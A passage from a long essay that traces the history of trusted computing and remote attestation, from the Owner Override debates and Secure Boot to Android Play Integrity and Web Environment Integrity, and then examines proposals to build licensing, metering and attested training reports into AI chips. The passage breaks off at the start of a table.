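The literary scholar Martin Eve raised self-binding again eleven years later, in response to an essay in which Stallman asked what it would mean for a computer to be loyal to its user. Stallman wanted such a computer to run any software the user installs and to refuse remote attestation. In *Tied to the mast*, Eve (2014) pointed out that these two rules conflict when the user wants to run Netflix, whose software reports to the company. He compared her to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.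 If she has ordered the machine to bind her, should it obey when she changes her mind? Eve asked Stallman which rule came first but didn't suggest an answer.

An owner with an override can always break a promise not to use it, so nobody has reason to believe her when she makes one. This is the companies' objection applied to one person. Kursawe and Stüble proposed something that might have answered it for the key that protects sealed files. The owner would decide when she first set up the chip whether she could ever obtain that key, and relying parties could see her choice. But the studio would then refuse every machine whose owner had kept access to the key, and the user in the numerical example would be back where she started. Unlike Odysseus, who chose the ropes freely, she would be giving up the key under threat of losing three services.

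### Written principles instead of an override

Intel and the Trusted Computing Group responded to such fears with statements of good practice. Intel's policy for LaGrande promised that owners would have to opt in. Schoen objected that Intel was treating control as the power to switch features on and off. He argued that people control their PCs because they can also install, inspect and remove software, not just turn the machine off.

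He described how LaGrande could help a program spy on its user. On an ordinary PC, researchers can take such a program apart and see what it sends. With LaGrande, the program could keep its records in sealed storage and encrypt them in transit so that only its maker could read them. The owner would know that her machine was sending something but not what, and the program could stop working if she blocked the transmission.

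Intel's policy was also voluntary. Schoen contrasted it with the contract for a copy-protection system that Intel had helped develop, which was legally binding and more than a dozen times as long. He did not see why Intel could oblige its licensees to restrict consumers but not to protect consumers' privacy.

In draft principles that EFF commented on in October 2004, the Trusted Computing Group condemned coercing people into using the chip, but said coercion was "completely appropriate" in some cases. It gave the example of a bank, which might not stay solvent for long if it did not insist on attestation. Schoen answered that no bank insisted on attestation at the time and that none appeared to have failed for lack of it. He expected firms to describe almost any demand as a business necessity, and competitors to make the same demand. The draft also allowed programs to reject a configuration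 only for "clearly-articulated security goals", but did not specify whose security counted or who had to be told the goals.

In the version it published in 2005, the Trusted Computing Group called coercion "not an appropriate use" of its technology. According to Stanford CIS (2005), it also told service providers not to require the technology unless the service needed that level of security. The document was non-binding guidance, and the Group admitted that it could do little about a manufacturer determined to subvert it. The Group owned no patents on its standard, so it had no licence to withdraw. By 2011 the Group had extended the principles to all its specifications and still listed owner control among its goals. It meant that owners could control whether the chip reports, but not what it reports.

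Another weakness was that the proposal depended on who counted as the "owner". The principles gave owners more power than users, which is harmless when they are the same person. But Stanford CIS warned that mobile networks had reasons to present themselves as the owners of their customers' phones. If networks were treated as the owners, they would have controlled the override instead of their customers.

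### When the owner is the party being checked

Schoen designed the override for a consumer whom stronger companies might pressure. The owner of a large group of AI chips is usually a company or a state, and a regulator or rival state wants the report because it does not take that owner's word. Suppose that an agreement allows a data centre to run only software that leaves the register at 5. Before seeing any report, an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator is cheating. If the chips cannot misreport, a cheat's chips show 15, so a report of 5 clears the operator. With an override, the cheat orders the chips to report 5, as an honest operator's chips do anyway. The chance of cheating after a report of 5 is then

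(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

which is what the inspector believed before. The report contains no information about the one thing the inspector wanted to know. Physical presence and a password do not help, because the operator has both. The operator could still use attestation to find out whether an intruder had changed the software, but that was never the inspector's concern.

The same is true when the relying party is weaker than the owner. *Interesting Uses of Trusted Computing* (Bechtold, 2004) distinguishes cases where a provider must trust its users from cases where a user must trust a provider. Someone who sends private documents to an AI service must trust the provider. The service, or the company that rents it computers, owns the hardware, and an override would let that owner deceive the user.

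Kursawe and Stüble's encrypted record would preserve more, since an inspector with grounds for suspicion could have it opened. That may be enough for a rule that a court can enforce with fines. But opening the record would come too late if the operator had already trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere, and it would do little against a state that no court can reach. Whoever holds the decryption key could also read every operator's records, and a chip manufacturer holding it may be subject to a rival government.

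Owners of AI chips still have reason to fear attestation. A laboratory with an unusual operating system might wait months for a regulator to examine it, just as a Samba user would have had to wait for Microsoft. Some of the safeguards from the dispute can protect such an owner without falsifying the reports that inspectors rely on.

Open specifications are the easiest to keep. Kursawe and Stüble asked the Trusted Computing Group to publish its intended uses and its assumptions about who must trust whom, so that people could argue about particular uses instead of guessing. For an AI chip, the published design would have to identify the owner as a possible adversary and list the rules that the hardware may enforce against the owner.

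A specification has little value if the chip does not follow it. Schoen, who credited the point to the cryptographer Rüdiger Weis, noted that a security chip has access to secrets and could leak them inside its attestations. Owners therefore need to inspect the firmware and confirm that their chips run the version they inspected. Inspectors need this as much as owners do, because a hidden function could serve either side. Inspecting the firmware does not rule out a back door in the circuits.

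Limits on what the chip reports would protect an operator's business. A list of everything on a machine can reveal commercial plans even if it names no person. An inspector who needs to know whether a training run stayed below an agreed size does not need the model or the name of the customer. Bechtold's rule on misuse could apply to whatever remains, so that a regulator might use a report to enforce the agreement but not to favour a domestic chip maker. (Designs for AI chips differ in how much they would disclose.)

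Finally, the owner could have a say in who verifies the reports. Schoen's scheme for registered parties would let an operator and a regulator agree on a verifier and keep everyone else from checking the chips. The verifier could examine the measurements and pass on only a verdict. The Trusted Computing Group deliberately designed its system without a single certifying authority, but Stanford CIS doubted that the market would keep it that way. A regulator will also accept only verifiers it trusts, so the owner has a real choice only if the regulator approves several verifiers and they don't all answer to the same government.

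## Later disputes over locked boot and attestation on PCs, phones and the web

Few PCs of the 2000s sent an attestation to an outsider, so most of the critics' fears went untested. Four later schemes provided a better test. In 2011 Microsoft told PC makers to lock the start-up process, and in 2021 it required a TPM for Windows 11. Google built a service that lets apps check the phones they run on, and in 2023 some of its engineers proposed a similar service for websites and browsers.

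### Secure Boot

Secure Boot is a feature of UEFI, the firmware standard that replaced the BIOS on PCs. The firmware checks the bootloader for a valid signature and refuses to start it without one, rather than only measuring it. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* explains that the firmware holds databases of known good signatures and checks drivers and the operating system against them. Secure Boot sends no report to anyone outside the machine, and Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview* notes that it doesn't need a TPM. It stops malware that loads before Windows and could otherwise hide from every program Windows runs, but it also stops any operating system whose maker has no key in the database.

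Microsoft announced in 2011 that PC makers would need Secure Boot to use the Windows 8 logo. That September Matthew Garrett, a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote on his blog about the consequences for Linux. *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux*, a guide for people who install Linux, describes much of the discussion that followed as "downright panicky". On 17 October the Free Software Foundation (2011), which Stallman had founded, invited the public to sign a statement warning that PCs might become unable to run anything but Windows.

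The foundation clarified that it opposed only "Restricted Boot", its name for machines whose users could neither switch off signature checks nor sign their own software (Slashdot, *FSF Does Want Secure Boot; They Just Want It Under User Control*). By July 2012 the statement had more than 30,000 signatures, according to a foundation message quoted by Techrights (2012), a blog that supported the campaign.

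Microsoft had by then changed its rules. In January 2012, Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 8 Secure Boot ARM Hardware* (2012) quoted a version that required ordinary PCs, those with x86 processors from Intel or AMD, to let a physically present user switch Secure Boot off in the firmware settings. Users could also add their own keys. The rules did not allow software to switch Secure Boot off, so a virus could not do so. Schoen's design for Owner Override had relied on the same distinction between a person at the machine and a program.

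Microsoft made the opposite rule for devices with ARM processors, then mostly phones and tablets, where users could neither disable Secure Boot nor add keys. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM* concluded that an ARM device sold with Windows 8 would never run another system. The campaign may have helped PC owners, since the concession came about three months after the foundation's statement, but it achieved nothing on ARM. Microsoft had more to lose on PCs, where many business customers ran Linux and a court had already found that it abused its monopoly.

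Being able to turn Secure Boot off did not fully solve the problem for Linux, because a newcomer who has to change firmware settings before trying a new system may give up. According to LWN, Garrett told an audience that the only sensible answer was to have Microsoft sign a Linux bootloader, "distasteful though it might be". Every certified PC had to trust Microsoft's key, and no Linux organisation had a key that was as widely trusted. Microsoft's signing service cost $99, according to Linux Magazine's *Red Hat Will Address Secure Boot Issue in Fedora 18*.

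Garrett wrote a small program called shim, which limits how often anyone has to ask Microsoft for a signature:

1. The firmware checks shim against Microsoft's key and starts it.
2. Shim checks the main Linux bootloader against a key that the Linux distributor built into shim, or against keys the owner has added.
3. The bootloader has the core of Linux checked in the same way and starts it.

The distributor can now update its bootloader and its version of Linux as often as it likes, because it does the signing for both. Slashdot's *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros* reported that smaller distributions could use shim without getting a key from Microsoft. On his blog, mjg59 (2013), Garrett wrote that Ubuntu had supported Secure Boot since October 2012 and Fedora since January 2013. He compared shim with a rival loader from the Linux Foundation, which stored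 hashes instead of keys, so its users had to approve a new hash after every update. The same upkeep made it hard to maintain lists of acceptable software for attestation.

The Free Software Foundation liked much of Fedora's thinking but saw serious problems in relying on Microsoft, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *FSF Weighs in on Secure Boot*. That reliance has since caused some trouble. In August 2024 a Windows update that blocked vulnerable bootloaders also stopped Linux from starting on some dual-boot PCs. Microsoft's original 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026, so PCs need its new ones before they will accept newly signed copies of shim.

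PC owners nevertheless kept their choice of operating system. By early 2015, according to *Managing EFI Boot Loaders for Linux*, frustration and practical workarounds had replaced the alarm. Users could disable Secure Boot, install an already signed bootloader, or install their own keys. That year Microsoft let manufacturers decide whether to include an off switch, and most kept it. ARM-based Windows tablets stayed locked, but few customers bought them and Microsoft abandoned the line. Buyers could choose other tablets, though these were often locked too.

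### Stallman's loyal computers

Stallman's 2014 principles, set out in *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, help distinguish Secure Boot from the three schemes that followed. He calls a computer loyal if it obeys the decisions its user expresses by running programs. Under his tests, users must be able to replace any software that someone else could replace, use any protocol, examine a running program, and do what they like with the data they receive. The hardware must not contain a programmable part that works for somebody else.

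Stallman accepts signature checks that are fully under the user's control, because they carry out her decisions about what to run. An x86 PC meets this standard if its owner can install her own keys, but a locked Windows tablet does not. He rejects remote attestation on every machine, because he wants a computer to do nothing that helps others on the network find out which code it runs. He argues that if a website admits only the original version of a free program, the program is "effectively nonfree" for anyone who uses that site, whatever the program's licence permits.

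His rule is broader than his reason justifies, because it would also stop an owner from checking her own PC from work, a kind of attestation in which Wagner had seen no conflict of interest. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, offers its users an app for this kind of check and is also one of the most vocal opponents of attestation to third parties.

### Windows 11 and online games

Microsoft announced in June 2021 that Windows 11 would require a TPM 2.0. The installer checks that the PC has one, but the owner does not have to prove to anyone what software the PC is running. Windows uses the TPM to protect sign-in keys and, with BitLocker, the disk. The firmware must support Secure Boot, but Windows can run with it turned off.

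Most objections therefore concerned cost and waste. Microsoft also required a fairly recent processor, so many PCs that worked well could not officially upgrade. Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, and Microsoft offered consumers one more year of security updates. Owners who did not want to buy a new PC could pay for or otherwise obtain those updates, move to Linux, or install Windows 11 by an unofficial route and accept that future updates might fail. Windows users had to have the chip, but none of this resembled the loss of control that Anderson and Stallman had feared in 2002.

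A shortage of customers with the right hardware had helped hold back Palladium, and Windows 11's TPM requirement removed that obstacle. After 2021, a company could assume that a customer with a supported Windows 11 PC had a TPM, and publishers of competitive games were among the first to use it.

Some cheating programs load as Windows kernel drivers before the game's anti-cheat software starts, so they can hide from it or feed it false information. Secure Boot and measured boot make this harder. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot for its shooter Valorant on Windows 11. In 2025 Electronic Arts required Secure Boot for Battlefield 6, and Activision required both features for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7. Activision also added remote attestation, so that a server checks the PC's start-up instead of relying on what software on the PC reports.

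In this case, the player's PC attests to the game's publisher. The player can refuse, but she then loses a game she may have paid for. Players on Linux cannot meet the requirements. Other players usually just have to change their firmware settings, which may be difficult on an older PC. The checks do not end cheating, because a cheater can plug in a card that reads the game's memory from outside Windows.

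Honest players often want their opponents checked, a benefit that Schoen conceded in 2003 Owner Override would give up. Games are therefore a poor example of a company imposing attestation against its customers' wishes. But they do show that what an owner loses by opting out can change after the machine is bought. Microsoft's certification rules let PC owners turn Secure Boot off without losing anything except its protection. Years later, owners could still turn it off in the firmware menu, but they lost access to certain games if they did, a change that didn't require Microsoft to alter its rules.

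### Android phones and Play Integrity

Attestation first became an everyday matter for ordinary consumers on phones. Google's early service for Android was SafetyNet. In 2022 Google announced a replacement, the Play Integrity API, and it shut SafetyNet down completely in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). For a banking app, the check runs roughly as follows:

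1. The app requests a verdict from Google's software on the phone and includes a value that ties the request to one transaction.
2. Google's software collects evidence about the phone, the system and the app. On newer phones this includes a statement signed by protected hardware.
3. Google evaluates the evidence and returns a signed token with its verdict.
4. The app passes the token to the bank's server, which decides whether to continue.

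In the terms used by Birkholz and colleagues, Google is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. The bank receives a grade, and Google maintains the list of acceptable systems so the bank does not have to.

The volunteer-run news site anoni.net explains the Play Integrity grades in *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026). *Basic integrity* allows phones that have an unlocked bootloader or that Google has not certified. *Device integrity* requires a genuine, certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, this includes hardware evidence that the bootloader is locked and that the phone loaded a certified manufacturer's system. A third grade, *strong integrity*, also requires recent security updates.

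GrapheneOS, a version of Android built from Google's open-source code with stronger security, passes the first check but lacks the certification for the second. A user unlocks the phone's bootloader to install it and can then relock the bootloader so that the phone starts only software signed by GrapheneOS. Google may therefore give the same answer for a carefully secured phone as for an altered or infected one, much as Schoen warned about hashes in 2003.

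GrapheneOS estimated in a discussion titled *it might actually be over* that about 10 per cent of banking apps block its system. The project has an interest in reassuring possible users, so the true share may be higher. If the 10 per cent figure held independently for each app, a customer with three banks would have a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of being unable to use at least one of their apps. GrapheneOS also reported that several banks, including Swissquote, had recently begun to allow its system.

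In 2026 GrapheneOS users reported that Volkswagen's app would no longer let them control their cars. Volkswagen said the app relies on "certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki. Google Wallet also won't make contactless payments on GrapheneOS. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that users in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America can use other payment apps, but North Americans, about 35 per cent of the project's users, have few alternatives.

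A Dutch case from October 2026 shows how owners can lose a feature they already had. After an update to ASN Bank's app, some customers whose phones ran independent operating systems could still see their accounts but could no longer reliably pay with Wero, the European service that is replacing the usual Dutch online payment method. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) found no announcement from the bank. Customers inferred the reason from error messages and replies to their complaints. This account relies on users' reports, and some payments on the same version of the app succeeded.

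Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative, explained its reasons in a letter that a customer posted. It wrote that Android's built-in hardware attestation can show that a key never left the phone's protected hardware, but not that the app and the running system are intact, while Play Integrity combines evidence about all three. GrapheneOS disputes this and recommends the built-in attestation, which also reports the key that verified the operating system at start-up. GrapheneOS publishes its keys so that banks can accept them alongside Google-certified systems. A bank can therefore check whether a phone runs unmodified GrapheneOS without Google's verdict. However, each bank would have to do some extra work for a small number of customers, and Schoen had expected this work to keep rare systems out.

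Security is sometimes a weak explanation for rejecting a phone. The financial company Revolut cited security when GrapheneOS users had trouble logging in. The GrapheneOS project replied that Revolut's app still supports Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*). A phone still running Android 9 may have years of unrepaired flaws. An app that accepts such a phone but rejects an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone is not selecting for the safest phones, although it may still keep out many fraudsters who use modified ones.

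GrapheneOS considers the arrangement a breach of competition law because Google certifies only devices whose makers accept its licence terms, and it has complained to the European Commission. One user also complained and posted the reply under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The Digital Markets Act sets rules for very large platforms, including Android. The officials said they would take his information into account but declined to discuss their talks with Google. The Commission opened formal proceedings on access to Android in January 2026, but the draft measures in its *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) are meant to help competing AI services. Rudra's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS said in November that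 it also wanted to talk to the US Department of Justice. So far no regulator has ordered Google to change Play Integrity.

PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reported that GrapheneOS considered Unified Attestation, a European rival to Google's service, to be no better. Using a different verifier would end the dependence on Google, but independent operating systems would still need someone else's approval.

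### Web Environment Integrity

Schoen warned in 2003 that websites might demand attestation to control which browsers people use. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let websites request it. A website would ask for a verdict on the visitor's device and browser, and an *attester* such as Google Play would sign one. According to 9to5Google, the intended uses included detecting fake engagement on social media, automated traffic on advertisements, phishing, cheating in web games and password guessing.

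Objections began as soon as the engineers announced a prototype. In the thread *Intent to Prototype* (2023), one developer asked how the proposal could comply with RFC 8890, an internet standards document titled "The Internet is for End Users". The developer, who had modified a phone, also feared losing access to the web. Mozilla and other browser makers opposed the plan too. EFF's *WEI?* pointed out that users could decline to send the report but could not alter it, as Owner Override would have allowed. It added that the benefits went mainly to owners of commercial services, and would reach users only if those companies spent their extra profits on them.

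The engineers had foreseen that sites might exclude people, and they considered a safeguard called a *holdback*. In a small, random share of cases, the browser would send no verdict even from an approved device. Suppose a shop has a million visits from genuine customers, 3,000 of them from unusual systems. Without a holdback, the shop would lose those 3,000 visits if it turned away everyone who lacked a verdict. With a holdback of 5 per cent, it would also lose about 50,000 visits from approved devices. The shop could still use the verdicts to estimate how much of its traffic was fraudulent, because it would know what share had been withheld by design.

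No safeguard discussed in the 2000s addressed coercion in quite this way. The owner did not have to falsify anything. The random gaps protected people with rare systems because a site could not exclude them without also losing many other visitors. But a holdback weakens the check for a site that has to decide about one visitor at a time, and the engineers did not commit to it. A site could also have asked the remaining 5 per cent to solve a puzzle, with no limit on how unpleasant it was.

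On 2 November 2023 Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the Web Environment Integrity proposal and would instead pilot a narrower version for web pages inside Android apps, aimed at companies that embed video or music there. Tsai (2023), in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API*, quotes The Register as saying that Apple had already shipped a related scheme, Private Access Tokens, for Safari. The Register thought Apple's version less worrying because Safari has a far smaller market share than Chrome. A website that admitted only Safari users would lose most of its audience, so sites could use Apple's tokens to let visitors skip a CAPTCHA but could hardly require them for access.

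### QR codes, age checks and identity wallets

In April 2026 Google introduced another way for websites to check a visitor's device. Zhen (2026) presented it as a defence against AI agents that commit fraud, in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*. When a site finds a request suspicious, it can display a QR code, which the visitor scans with a phone. According to Google Cloud's *Select challenge types*, the phone must be an iPhone or an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play services, the proprietary software that independent versions of Android often leave out. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* therefore predicts problems for people who use those versions.

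*Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (Doctorow, 2026), written for EFF, describes this as the return of Web Environment Integrity. The difference is that a visitor can shop with any browser on her PC but needs a second device that Google or Apple recognises. For now, Google calls the method experimental and still offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't use it, which makes it much milder than EFF suggests. But the puzzles may not last. Google designed the QR code to resist AI, and fraudsters whose AI agents can solve picture puzzles will choose those instead, so sites will have a reason to want the puzzles removed.

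Governments have begun to rely on attestation too. The Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet enforces Play Integrity, according to Consumer Rights Wiki. In February 2025, users asked the developers to drop the requirement because it kept people with independent operating systems or older phones from using digital government documents. The EU's age-verification app, which lets people prove they are old enough for a website without giving their name or birth date, drew similar complaints. *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* objected on political as well as technical grounds, saying the plan would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Attestation News*).

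In the summer of 2026, one of the age project's maintainers confirmed that "hardware-bound attestation is a requirement of this project". Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) explains that this does not require anyone to approve the whole operating system, although the argument had treated the two as one. The project wants the secret key behind each proof of age to stay in protected hardware, so that an adult cannot copy it and share it with large numbers of teenagers. The specification leaves checks such as Play Integrity to whoever deploys the app, so countries may differ. However, providers are expected to issue proofs only to apps on a list kept by the European Commission, so an app that a volunteer compiles from the published code may not work with the real service.

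Bradbury (2026), in *Your phone or computer may soon ask how old you are*, reports that California and Colorado will instead require operating systems to collect users' ages, possibly with an exemption for open-source software. The laws don't address attestation, but they give developers whose apps rely on the reported age a new reason to check that the operating system is genuine.

Attestation is also returning to personal computers. According to Tsai's roundup, Apple is bringing App Attest, its counterpart to Play Integrity, to the Mac with macOS 27. One developer welcomed it as a way to protect the servers behind his app's features from unauthorised programs.

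### What set the four cases apart

| Scheme | Default setting | Cost of opting out | Power of the relying party | What the owner can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure Boot on x86 PCs | On | A change in the firmware settings, and since 2021 some games | None at first, because nobody received a report; Microsoft held the key that mattered | A menu setting and a refusal at start-up |
| Windows 11 and games | TPM required; Secure Boot optional until a game demands it | An older Windows or another system; for players, the game | A publisher can exclude a player from its own games | Published requirements and usually a clear error message |
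| Play Integrity | Built into certified phones; each app decides whether to check | Contactless payments, some banks and a car app, perhaps official documents | Each service decides alone, but Google grades the phones for all of them | Often only a feature that stops working |
| Web Environment Integrity | Never deployed | Potentially any website | Any website, with a few companies as attesters | A public proposal, but little sign of the check itself |

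Default settings explain little about the opposition to these systems. Secure Boot was on from the start, but most of its opponents dropped their objections once they could turn it off and keep using their PCs. Play Integrity does nothing until an app calls it, but an owner whose bank refuses her phone has no setting to override the refusal and must switch banks or use a second phone. This fits Schoen's argument about voluntary reports, since refusing to send them becomes harder as more services request them.

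Google withdrew Web Environment Integrity within six months but has kept expanding Play Integrity, though the two work in much the same way. This is partly because the browser proposal appeared in public before any website could use it, so developers and rival browser makers could attack a single plan. Banks, payment firms and a car maker, however, each decided separately to use Android's checks, and customers often found out only when something failed. People also expect to reach any website with any browser, but they were already used to getting apps from a store that Google controls.

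The number of people affected also matters. Web Environment Integrity threatened anyone who blocks advertisements, whereas GrapheneOS has so few users that a bank loses little business by excluding them. The critics of 2002 imagined that attestation would eventually trap most users, as with Anderson's law firms. On phones, most owners have accepted it without knowing it exists, and it shuts out a minority whose systems may be safer than some that banks accept.

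## Proposals to build verification and licensing into AI chips

In January 2024, two American think tanks proposed that governments check AI chips, similar to how banks and game publishers check customers' devices before providing service, and that chips without official permission slow down or stop. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January, and RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, on 18 January. They were the first full accounts of *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, features built into an AI chip or its firmware to verify or limit how, where or by whom the chip is used.

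Both papers responded to American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS argued that broad controls harmed American chip firms and were hard to enforce, because smugglers were already moving chips across borders. If a chip could prove how its owner was using it, or stop working for an unauthorized owner, the government could permit more sales. The subtitle of RAND's paper presents the mechanisms as a way to exempt chips from the controls.

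The proposals take much of their technology from trusted computing, including signed firmware, keys that stay inside the chip, and remote attestation. CNAS noted that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of these features. The proposals add a meter, because a TPM records which software started but not how much work the machine then did. They also add enforcement. The security module CNAS proposed could itself block the chip.

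RAND focused on two mechanisms. The first is the operating licence, a signed, expiring permission to use the chip. The second, the fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer could use small groups for ordinary work but could not easily join them into a supercomputer for training a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips with fast links between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) added signed reports on training runs and location checks. US senators have since included location checks in the Chip Security Act.

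### An operating licence from issue to refusal

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version of a licence, one that a firmware update could bring to chips already in use. The licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. (It is separate from the export licence that a government grants to a seller.) Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, this lasts

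10^15 / (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds

or a little under eight days of continuous use. The procedure runs as follows:

1. *Issue.* The owner sends the regulator the IDs of its chips, along with any details the regulator requires, such as their location or purpose. The regulator signs a licence for each chip.
2. *Start-up.* The chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, then looks in its memory for a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, compares the ID with its own, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
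3. *Use.* The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
4. *Expiry.* When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. *Refusal.* If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The regulator never needs a connection to the chip, so the scheme also works in data centres that keep their machines off the internet. The regulator stops a chip by withholding its next licence.

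The ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents her from using the same licence twice. She could also try to install older firmware that has no licensing, so the chip has to store a record of the oldest version it may accept. An owner who expects trouble might stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators require an attestation that she has used her old ones before they issue more.

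The record of used licences has to survive attempts to erase it. Petrie proposes keeping it in spare fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of them. If a chip has 100 and burns one for each eight-day licence, it will run out of fuses after about two years. To keep the chip working for five years, each licence would have to last more than 18 days, and a thief who stole the chip just after a renewal could use it for that long.

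Designs differ in how severely they restrict an unlicensed chip. According to Ansari, chips under RAND's scheme would fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance. A regulator's clerical error would therefore hurt a hospital almost as much as shutting its chips down completely. Other researchers would let an unlicensed chip keep working under simple restrictions, such as a limit on how many other chips it can connect to.

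*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a later proposal, spreads the licence check across thousands of small circuits. Each circuit controls an essential part of the chip and stops that part when its own allowance runs out, so an attacker could not free the chip by disabling a single check. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

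### An attested report on a training run

A regulator cannot determine from a chip's licence what the chip computed. Start-up measurements add little, because the same software can train a small model or a huge one. To check a model's size, the regulator needs signed counts of the work done and has to combine them across all the chips used to train it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a way to build verification and licensing into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second computer, the *guarantee processor*, which would handle everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip.

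Suppose a developer wants to show that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. This example uses only three chips, each doing far more work than a real chip could, to keep the numbers short.

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its chip. It signs a receipt that gives the count and identifies the data that went in and the result that came out.
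2. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip, which adds its own.
3. When training ends, the processors trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which the model started, taking care to count nothing twice. The total is 3 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24.
4. They replace the receipts with one signed statement that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations.
5. The developer sends the statement to the regulator, which checks the signature. The regulator does not learn the exact total or see any of the data.

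The statement covers only one model, and the developer may have trained a larger one on the same chips. To rule this out, the developer has to account for everything the data centre did. If the centre can perform 100 × 10^24 operations in a month and the receipts cover 92 × 10^24, 8 × 10^24 are unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle, or the developer may be hiding something. That amount is too small for a run above the threshold, but two such months would be enough. The method also fails if the developer has a second data centre that the regulator doesn't know about, so Petrie and colleagues would add a register of chips and supervision of the factories that make them.

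A chip cannot determine whether someone looking for a security hole wants to repair it or exploit it, because the computation can be the same. It also cannot certify that a model is "safe" unless someone first defines the word precisely enough for a program to test. In such cases the regulator would have to examine the detailed receipts, and the developer would lose much of its privacy.

### Estimates and prototypes

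CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to build its mechanisms with adequate security. Petrie thought that a trial version of licensing in firmware would take about three months and a sturdier version six, but both would be much weaker than what CNAS proposed and would add no protection against an owner who attacks the hardware. Neither estimate includes the time new chips would take to replace old ones, which Ansari, citing the full CNAS study, puts at another four years.

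Almost three years later, little of this exists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave about $4 million to projects on flexible guarantees in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. But *Can hardware save us from software*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the technology was not ready for use and that no project was active at the time.

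In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use, working from published descriptions and not from tests on chips. The ones that regulators could already use, such as inspections and cloud companies' billing records, mostly required no change to the chip. Meters on the chip, licences that the hardware enforces and signed reports on training all still needed research and development. Ansari compared three ways of building the meter:

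| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse the performance counters already on chips such as the H100 | Cheapest, because the counters exist | Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Put a guarantee processor in an enclosure with the chip | One boundary to defend | One point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip |
| Spread small security circuits across the chip | No single circuit whose failure frees the chip | Exposed to probing, and 40,000 transistors may leave too little room for defences |

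Other researchers have looked for methods that do not need trusted hardware, partly because attackers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) evaluates four tests that measure the speed or memory use of a GPU, the type of processor used for most AI work, as it performs a set task. The results depend on the chip's design and on what it is doing. Such tests could indicate that a GPU is busy, but they provide much less information than a signed record of a training run.

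### Rohlf's comparison with DRM

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) read both think tanks' papers that April and called the idea "conceptually very similar" to DRM. In both cases the seller relies on a device to restrict what the customer does with it. The customer has the device and can take as long as she likes to break it, and the film industry's experience suggests that she, or another customer, will succeed.

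But computing power can't be copied like a film, where one unprotected copy can supply everyone. If a million people each owned one AI chip and had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of success as the film buyers in the earlier example, they would free about ten chips from their restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier training run at more than 100,000 H100s. A model trained on freed chips is a file that anyone can copy, but someone would first have to free enough chips to train it.

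This advantage depends on attackers having to start again with every chip. Rohlf made the same distinction. If an attacker needs special equipment to extract a different key from each chip, the cost grows with the number of chips, which he thought was the best a designer could hope for. But if all the chips run firmware with the same bug, one program can unlock them all, and the regulator has the same problem as the film studio. The table shows how much the method matters to an attacker who wants 100,000 chips for one training run.

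| Method | Attacks needed |
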